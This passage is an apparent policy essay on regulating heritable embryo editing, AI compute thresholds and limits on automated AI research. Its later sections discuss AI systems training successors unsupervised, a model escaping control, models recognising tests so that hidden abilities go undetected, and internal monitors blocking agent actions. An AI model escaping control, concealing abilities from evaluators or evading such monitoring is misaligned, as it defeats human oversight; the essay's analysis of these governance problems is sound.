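The confusion arose partly because the underlying law was unclear. Section 57 of the Act prohibits reproductive cloning, and lawyers disagree about whether it also covers heritable editing. In Britain, no one could have mistaken a list of ethical conditions for permission, because the criminal law plainly forbids it.

A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 discussed what should replace the section but reached no decision. The legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued there that heritable editing should count as constitutionally protected reproductive choice, so the state would have to justify any restriction. Wits University reports that Thaldar and another legal scholar, Sheetal Soni, want a legislative process that does not assume the answer.

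### Companies and a ten-year halt

In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. They repeated the call in November after news reports about companies that wanted to edit embryos. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that the technology is ready. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give three reasons to wait at least ten years: little medical need, unproven safety, and unsettled questions of ethics and governance. Their field also has an interest in avoiding a scandal over edited babies, which could damage public trust in treatments for living patients.

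The companies are small, and their plans change quickly. Undark (2026) names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as companies that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Cathy Tie, one of the founders, then started Origin Genomics, which is testing its methods on cells in New York. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Tie had earlier told NPR that she wanted to do the work "in the light". Hank Greely, a Stanford bioethicist, warned that start-ups that move too fast in this field risk harming babies.

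None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy, and privately funded laboratory work on embryos is legal in much of the United States. But in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries where Baylis and colleagues found a prohibition with possible exceptions. If companies choose countries this way, the gaps between national bans will matter more than the number of countries that have one.

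### Editing without cutting the DNA in two

In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University removed one of the main technical objections to embryo editing. Standard CRISPR cuts both DNA strands, and early embryos repair such cuts badly. In Egli's earlier experiments, about half of the embryos failed to repair the target gene properly, and some lost a whole chromosome. Base editing instead nicks only one strand and changes a single DNA letter.

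Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, compared the two methods on the same three genes: PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and two genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin.

| Result | Standard CRISPR | Base editing |
|---|---|---|
| Cells examined for broken chromosomes | 23 | 117 |
| Breaks at the targeted genes | 25 | 0 |
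| Large deletions found at the targeted genes | 2 | 0 |

The edits were less uniform than these figures suggest. When the researchers injected the editor as a protein and targeted PCSK9, 61 percent of cells had the change in both copies of the gene, 23 percent in one, and 16 percent in neither. Seven of nine embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells differed genetically. The guide molecule for the haemoglobin genes also caused unintended edits at 11 of 14 suspected sites, although the one for PCSK9 caused almost none.

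Mosaicism makes an embryo hard to test. Suppose a tenth of its cells lack the edit and a clinic examines five cells chosen at random. The chance that all five look correct is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. In practice, clinics take cells from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, so they learn even less about the future child. Checking every cell would destroy the embryo.

Jerabek and colleagues call clinical use premature and note that neither of their edits would qualify under the academies' latest report, which would consider only edits that produce common, naturally occurring versions of a gene. He Jiankui used the earlier criteria in the opposite way. Jerabek and colleagues' paper is some evidence that a published standard can restrain scientists who intend to follow it.

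The study appeared in Nature in September. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) quotes Jerabek as saying that the group aimed to understand DNA repair, not to develop a way of modifying embryos. Others doubt that the research can be kept separate from embryo modification. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told Zimmer that the researchers were giving "baby improvers" a "how-to manual". Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height, will help pay for Egli's next experiments.

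### The arguments since June

Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, wants at least a temporary moratorium on heritable use but no ban on laboratory work like Egli's. Alexis Komor, who works on base editing in San Diego, was more fatalistic. "The cat's out of the bag," she told Scientific American in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* complains that journalists treated Niakan's experiment as further proof of safety, although she had deliberately disabled a gene that embryos need to develop.

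In 2022, most members of a British citizens' jury of people affected by genetic disease voted to ask the government to consider changing the law banning heritable genome editing. A co-author of Niakan's study writes in Progress Educational Trust's *Base editing in human embryos* that the jury changed the direction of her research.

In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international rules before heritable gene editing gets closer to clinics, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports that in November Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued against the ban, on the grounds that new ways of reversing an edit weaken the case for it. Reversibility would answer the objection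 that descendants are stuck with a mistake, but it would not help a child already harmed by one, and someone would still have to show that the reversal was safe.

### Why have there been so few births?

The bans have not been narrowed, and China and Japan have made theirs stricter. As far as anyone can tell, nobody has broken the bans since 2019. But an edited child looks like any other, so a discreet clinic might never be discovered. The world learned of He Jiankui's experiment only because a journalist found the trial records and He then announced the births.

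The clean record may also have causes other than law. Until 2026, the available methods often severely damaged chromosomes, which would have deterred most doctors regardless of the law. Few couples need editing to have a healthy child. Any scientist who tried it would also risk being shunned, as He Jiankui was.

The survey by Baylis and colleagues allows a rough test of whether law is the main obstacle to heritable editing. Of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 21 did not prohibit it, and no edited birth is known in any of them. If law were the main obstacle, some doctor should have gone to one of those countries by now to attempt it. This points towards poor technique and low demand as the main obstacles, although many of those countries have few laboratories able to do the work, and a visiting scientist would still have to answer to colleagues at home.

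A Russian case suggests that a government's refusal can matter even without a clear ban. In 2019 the biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, which Russian law did not plainly forbid. That October the health ministry announced that such work would be premature. Rebrikov had said he would seek approval first, and he is not known to have gone ahead. There was some demand outside Russia too. Within days of He Jiankui's announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai asked him for training in embryo editing.

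Better editing methods will make these explanations easier to separate. If researchers solve mosaicism and births soon follow in countries without bans but not in countries with them, the bans will explain much of the difference. If there are still no births anywhere, low demand is the likelier reason. Companies' records could show the effect of the law earlier, for example if investors or doctors were satisfied with the science but rejected a project because of the FDA clause. A fair test of conditional pathways would require a country to adopt one for editing, give a regulator the power to refuse applications, and publish the refusals.

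## Do computing thresholds for AI keep their meaning?

Lawmakers usually identify the most powerful AI models by setting a threshold for training compute. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model every year. Missile exporters faced a slower version of this problem when new weapons changed the significance of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range.

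### What each threshold triggers

Most of the thresholds make a developer report or publish something. Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans anything.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety information and reports of serious incidents | Took effect January 2026 |
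| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Draft treaty, monitored runs | 10^22 | Approval in advance and monitoring | Proposal |
| Draft treaty, further training of older models | 10^23 | Ban | Proposal |
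| Draft treaty, all training | 10^24 | Ban | Proposal |

California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to change the number.

The European threshold of 10^25 creates only a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or it learns that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. A company that adapts somebody else's model takes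 on a developer's duties if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August as planned, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases.

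The draft treaty is much stricter. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would show inspectors all its code and training data and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The separate limit of 10^23 applies to models that exist when the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. Many are public, so nobody could recall them, but governments could still forbid large modifications.

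Runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission. This threshold is consistent with the draft's hardware limit, which allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. These perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run of 10^22 would take them about a week. A run of 10^24 would take two years, even if the chips were never idle.

### Why lawmakers count operations

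*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives several reasons for basing thresholds on compute. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, and a cloud company might be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

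Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and testing afterwards may come too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone has trained it, a government might never be able to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett helped write the draft treaty, so his paper is not independent support for it, but this argument doesn't depend on the treaty's numbers.

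### Raise the number or lower it?

A computing threshold meant to identify the most advanced models of the day has to rise over time, while one meant to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous has to fall.

The EU's threshold is meant for the first purpose, since the law presumes that a model above 10^25 matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company using a fiftieth of the leader's compute crosses any fixed threshold about two and a half years after the leader. A threshold that once covered only a few leading models therefore soon covers many ordinary ones. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass 10^25.

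Article 51 of the Act (text on ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. In spring 2026, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as under review, but the Commission had not committed to changing it. Erben and colleagues recommend setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly.

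Scher and colleagues have the second purpose, which is to keep every model below a dangerous level of ability, no matter how many developers could reach it. Their threshold therefore has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Paris can want a higher threshold and the drafters a lower one even if they agree on how fast the technology is changing.

### Three years under a fixed cap

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) compares estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. In a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. A separate estimate, based on the falling price of running openly available models, is that the gain from better algorithms is about threefold a year.

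Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the cap stays at 10^24 operations. After one year, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 operations when the cap was set. After three years, it produces one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25, well above the European threshold for systemic risk. Developers could reach this ability without ever breaking the cap. To keep ability constant, regulators would have had to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 by then.

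The unmonitored runs are a bigger problem. If efficiency keeps improving, a training run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, will eventually produce a model as capable as one that once took 10^24.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Earlier run that a 10^24 run matches after three years | Years until 10^22 does what 10^24 once did |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
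| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 2.0 |

### How fast is the drift?

Researchers disagree about which row of the table is right. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calculated rates directly from individual models, a method it calls quite unreliable, and got anything from twofold to 400-fold. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and many of the estimates rest on only a few models. Developers may also tune their models to do well on the tests that measure ability, which would make progress look faster than it is.

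The highest estimates of algorithmic progress mostly describe catching up with existing models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls after some model has reached it. One way to catch up with less compute is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability for about 3 percent of the compute. The draft treaty would leave today's strongest models in use, so developers could keep distilling them in runs below the cap unless the rules on methods prevented it.

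A cap on computing might itself slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that save more compute in larger runs. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in experiments at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparent progress could therefore have come from using old inventions in larger runs, and a fixed cap would stop runs from growing beyond it. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so a cap would make new ones harder to find.

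This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and applying the results to runs of 10^23 means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A threefold rate is a reasonable planning figure under a cap, although nobody has yet observed progress under one.

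### More ability from the same training run

The estimates above mostly measure a model's initial training, called pre-training. Developers then improve the model with post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct answers to hard problems. The gains can be large enough that a model trained with less compute outperforms one trained with more. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

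According to the same page, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some tests. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If another jump of that size were added to three years of threefold annual progress, a run at the 10^24 cap would match an earlier run of about 1.9 × 10^26, which exceeds even California's threshold.

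Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer. None of the thresholds includes the operations a model uses to answer a question, so none of them accounts for this gain. However, very long reasoning takes many chips, and Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of it may be possible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring.

### How the draft treaty tries to stop the drift

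Scher and colleagues accept that a fixed number would not be enough. Their draft supports it in several ways:

- It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. An international office would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under supervision.
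- Any run above 10^22 may use only techniques on an approved list. A new technique in a developer's code would also be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.
- The head of the technical body can lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, subject to the 30-day limit and the American and Chinese vetoes. The same power covers the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research.

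Lowering the threshold without controlling research would work for only a few years. If training became three times as efficient every year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

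Controlling research poses different problems. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted work, so governments could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. But a researcher can move to a country that won't cooperate, and a state may refuse to open its secret programmes to inspectors. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

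### Is it still a threshold?

The draft comes close to a comprehensive ban for anyone trying to build better general-purpose AI. A mathematician who finds a way to train language models with much less computing power could break the research rules without running a large experiment, and the draft has no exemption for small amounts of prohibited research. It also presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks its training limits is aimed at superintelligence.

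For everyone else it remains a graduated limit, because they could still use existing models and develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis.

The research rules are less precise than a numerical threshold. Inspectors can count operations, but they have to judge whether an idea would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. A method that improves a medical model may improve a general one too. American officials have similar difficulty deciding whether a virus experiment has a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome.

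Barnett thinks holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. If he is right, a compute cap alone can delay AI briefly, but a long halt needs something much closer to a ban.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that more capable monitoring can harm an agreement. He imagines a modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, without having to stop developing AI. To check a declaration, an inspector may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information shows how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where its weak points are. A data centre may also serve both commercial customers and the armed forces.

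Better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and study them later with stronger AI. A government that foresees this will offer less information. Its rival will then doubt its compliance more and demand more access, which will make the government more afraid of spying.

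Daley's point about the inspection quotas of 1963, that adequate verification is a political judgement, also applies to computing thresholds. In the test-ban debates, opponents assumed that muffling an explosion would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty. Parties to a compute agreement would have to judge when more efficient training has made the threshold obsolete. Technical evidence narrows the range of sensible answers but does not settle the question, and opponents can present every remaining gap as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

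He proposes monitoring systems that show whether a country is complying and reveal as little else as possible, with records that let the inspected country see what was collected. He also wants joint technical tests before negotiators take fixed positions. An international group of scientists did this for the 1996 nuclear test ban, but the work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

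The nuclear record only partly supports Daley. The United States and the Soviet Union largely settled their argument about the size of Soviet tests by measuring each other's explosions, so more access can also build confidence. But measuring an explosion reveals much less than reading the code and data that Scher and colleagues want inspectors to see. Their draft bars inspectors from removing data and requires a log of what they view, though inspectors would still remember what they had read. The list of approved techniques might reduce this problem, because developers would have fewer secret methods to protect.

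### Good enough for now?

Daley still thinks monitoring training compute is workable in the near term. A very large training run needs many chips, a lot of power and careful coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. Barnett adds that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that a few factories make nearly all the best chips. Erben and colleagues concede that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, but they find that every other measure available before release is worse.

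Critics can accept all of this and still object that a computing threshold measures the wrong thing. It misses a small model with excellent post-training and catches a large, mediocre one. Continual updates also make the threshold harder to apply, because regulators have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. If the rule is badly written, a developer could exploit such ambiguities, or divide a training run among several sites, without technically violating it.

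These faults are tolerable in a law that uses the number to decide which models to examine more closely. If the European threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has to file some documents and can ask for an exemption. If it misses a dangerous one, the Commission can still designate it. A ban depends much more on getting the number right, because a threshold set too low stops useful work and one set too high may allow a model that nobody can recall. Finding a violation late doesn't help much. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

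## Where would a limit on automated AI research draw its line?

An inspector can count training operations, but nobody has a comparable unit for research that AI systems do themselves. Even a limit of zero is hard to define, because AI developers have long used software to help build AI, and its share of the work has grown gradually. In nuclear testing, zero yield has a physical meaning because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out.

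### Four jobs for an AI system

A company developing its next model could give an AI system any of these jobs:

| What the AI system does | What people still do | Why it is hard to draw a line just before this job |
|---|---|---|
| Completes code while a programmer types | Design and check the program | Older tools, such as compilers, also rewrite and improve code automatically |
| Runs experiments that a researcher has planned | Choose the question and interpret the results | A coding assistant that tests its own code is already running small experiments |
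| Chooses the research direction | Set the goal and the budget | An agent that ranks ten ideas for a researcher has already done much of the choosing |
| Trains its successor unattended | Nothing until the model is finished | A person who approves every step without reading it makes the work "attended" |

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the use of AI to improve AI "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without anyone intervening or understanding the work. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and he wants a principled way to draw a line between the two ends.

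A limit of zero set at the near end would forbid programmers from using tools they have relied on for years. Set at the far end, it would forbid only work that no person supervises, and a company could comply by adding a nominal supervisor. A researcher who has to approve each of the 200 decisions an agent makes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

The nearest equivalent to a nuclear chain reaction would be research that keeps improving AI without human researchers. A limit there would be meaningful, but a company might learn that it had reached this point only by letting the process run.

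### How much of the work AI already does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and leadership to full autonomy. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

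Anthropic produced the estimate by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into several hundred types. Claude, the company's model, investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

A law could turn this measure into a threshold, for example by letting AI systems lead at most 25 percent of a company's research tasks. A company with 100 tasks, 26 of them led by AI, would be over the limit. But if it split ten of its human-led tasks into three each, it would have 120 tasks, and the AI share would fall to about 22 percent without any change in the work.

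A given increase in the AI share also speeds up research more when the share is already high. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the AI share measured in working time. That factor is 1.35 at 26 percent, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Experiments also need time on chips, so the real gains would be smaller. This is a reason to set the threshold at a high share, but a share that can rise by 25 points in six months leaves regulators little time to react.

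### What researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eleven of those interviewed worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seven had written relevant papers, eight were recruited through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The sample was not random, and people who worry about automated research may have been more willing to talk about it.

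The participants disagreed about red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. This definition covers warning thresholds as well as bans, so the disagreement doesn't show how many participants would support a ban.

A forecasting researcher raised the most fundamental objection, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway self-improvement. Inspectors could enforce a ban on models that score above 80 percent on a test of AI research skills. But the ban could cover a model that scores 85 percent and can't finish a real project, while allowing one that scores 75 percent but succeeds when thousands of copies work together. Compute thresholds and missile range limits have the same weakness, but they are at least based on physical quantities.

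A line based on the type of work has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model-building into engineering and research, and 15 of the interviewees made a comparable distinction between having ideas and carrying them out. Most expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A law could therefore let AI systems do the engineering and reserve the research for people. But one professor expected AI to automate research through an enormous search over design choices, which the law might class as engineering.

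Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce red lines without unjustifiable surveillance. Some worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. But a former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule can't adapt to circumstances, but everybody can see what it requires, which was also Schelling's case for "no gas".

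Almost all the participants favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, but only five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. Someone can want both, so their support for transparency is not evidence that researchers oppose limits. Anthropic's 26 percent figure is the kind of information they wanted companies to report, although Anthropic published it voluntarily.

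### Three proposals and the forms they resemble

| Proposal | Historical form | What it restricts | Who could allow more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing dialogue on AI safety | Ban with a licence | AI systems that copy or improve themselves | Whoever gives "explicit human approval" |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Timed pause | Using a much stronger new model to help build later ones | Nobody for 60 to 90 days; an agency could extend the wait |
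| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Close to a comprehensive ban | Research that would advance general-purpose AI | An international body |

The Beijing rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. Field and colleagues word it in two ways, which would work quite differently as law. Under the first, no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". A manager could comply by giving a single approval for a year of unattended work. Under the second, no system should "be able to" do these things without human "approval and assistance". A model with that ability would break the rule even if it never used it, and people would have to take part in any copying or improvement.

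A rule based on what an AI system can do would be unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Neither wording of the Beijing rule requires the approval to come from outside the company. American reviews of virus research had a similar flaw when the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it for review.

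Amodei's wait would end on a set date, regardless of what anyone had learned by then, unless an agency extended it. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by releasing a series of small upgrades. If "significantly" meant at least 10 percent better on some measure, three upgrades of 9 percent each would improve a model by about 30 percent without triggering a wait.

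The 14-day version that Anthropic is testing on itself covers only capabilities research, so the company can use a new model for safety research immediately. But the same experiment can serve both purposes, for example when a new training method makes a model both more obedient and more useful.

The waits would probably delay AI by months, rather than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down could provide. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it applied to every small improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they use the same group's model, so their result is not independent of Lifland's. The effect is small because researchers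 would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

Lifland welcomes the wait but would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. He also sees more promise than Amodei does in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. The cap would apply whether people or AI systems ran the experiments, so nobody would have to measure automation. But more efficient experiments would weaken it, just as better algorithms weaken a cap on training compute.

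The draft treaty also does not need to define automation, because it restricts certain research no matter who does it. Its drafters wanted governments to act before AI systems could do much of AI development. After that point, governments would have to control how people use finished models as well as how companies train new ones, which Scher and colleagues consider more invasive. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, that point may be close or already past.

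### Could anyone verify a ban on research?

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), one of the treaty's drafters, catalogues 28 measures governments could use to check that others are obeying a research ban, from rewards for whistleblowers to AI systems that screen a company's code. He does not try to settle which research governments should ban, although that choice affects how easily they could detect violations.

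Small experiments are the easiest to hide. According to a study Scher cites, developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is less than half the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting secret research when someone tried to use the results. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the researchers would want to test theirs on a large cluster. The draft treaty's check for unfamiliar methods in training code could expose them there. The check would not catch a project with its own secret data centre, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

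Today a secret AI project needs chips and skilled people, who can become whistleblowers. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, which makes a limit harder to enforce. But automation also makes monitoring easier, because inspectors could read everything an AI system writes on monitored chips with fewer legal and moral objections than they would face if they watched human researchers as closely.

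Scher suggests that an agreement might also prevent developers from training models that can automate the banned research. It could limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some level on tests of AI research ability. The 5 percent limit would still allow a lot of code. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 10 billion parameters could train on nearly 17 trillion tokens without passing 10^24 operations. Five percent of that is more than 800 billion tokens of code, perhaps enough for the model to learn to program quite well.

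A deeper problem with the limit on test scores, which Scher acknowledges, is that nobody can currently establish the most a model can do. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score can't prove compliance, because the testers may have failed to bring the ability out and models are getting better at recognising tests.

Neither limit would affect capable models that already exist. Scher proposes stronger security to stop them from spreading, but he doubts that companies could keep them from a well-resourced government. He is unsure how easy verification would be, and he warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression.

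### Where the historical cases fail to transfer

Automated AI research happens inside a company's own computers and emits nothing like the seismic signal of a nuclear test. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The amount of activity is also very large. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them.

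This secrecy is a reason to prefer an absolute limit, if drafters can define one. An employee who sees a single forbidden run can report it without knowing anything else about the company. But inspectors enforcing a cap of 50 percent would have to measure all of the company's research.

Automated AI research is also already part of AI companies' daily work. Many countries banned heritable genome editing before anyone had tried it. The nuclear powers did have to give up tests they were already conducting, but they could stop on a particular day. A comprehensive ban would require AI companies to remove AI from most of their research just as it was becoming more useful to them. This favours a graduated limit, which would let them keep some of that benefit.

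A limit on automated AI research would depend on companies as much as on governments. A treaty on nuclear tests needed the consent of states that controlled their own weapons laboratories, whereas several competing companies develop AI, sometimes in the same country. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors.

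A single company could also stop by itself. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that the company could define "stopped" to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everybody else. It might halt only its largest training runs, or it might also halt small-scale research on new capabilities. Under Irving's plan, it could resume if its rivals did not stop too.

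The importance of companies in AI mostly favours licensing, because a government has powers to inspect and fine companies that it lacks over other states. Britain's fertility regulator has such powers over clinics. But strict rules in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

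A single breach may also be irreversible. After an illegal nuclear test, other governments can respond with sanctions or tests of their own. If a company trained a model that could improve itself and escape control, it might be impossible to recall. An escaped pandemic virus is the closest precedent among the earlier cases. The risk of an irreversible breach favours an absolute limit, since regulators could not learn from the first failure and adjust the rule.

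A ban on automated AI research would most plausibly target AI systems that train their successors without human supervision. The law would have to say how much a supervisor must understand and decide, so that a nominal one did not count. Amodei says AI can't yet build its successors unaided, so companies would give up little by accepting the ban today, just as armies gave up little when they accepted the ban on blinding lasers. As AI systems came closer to building their successors unaided, companies would have more to lose from the ban and more reason to oppose it.
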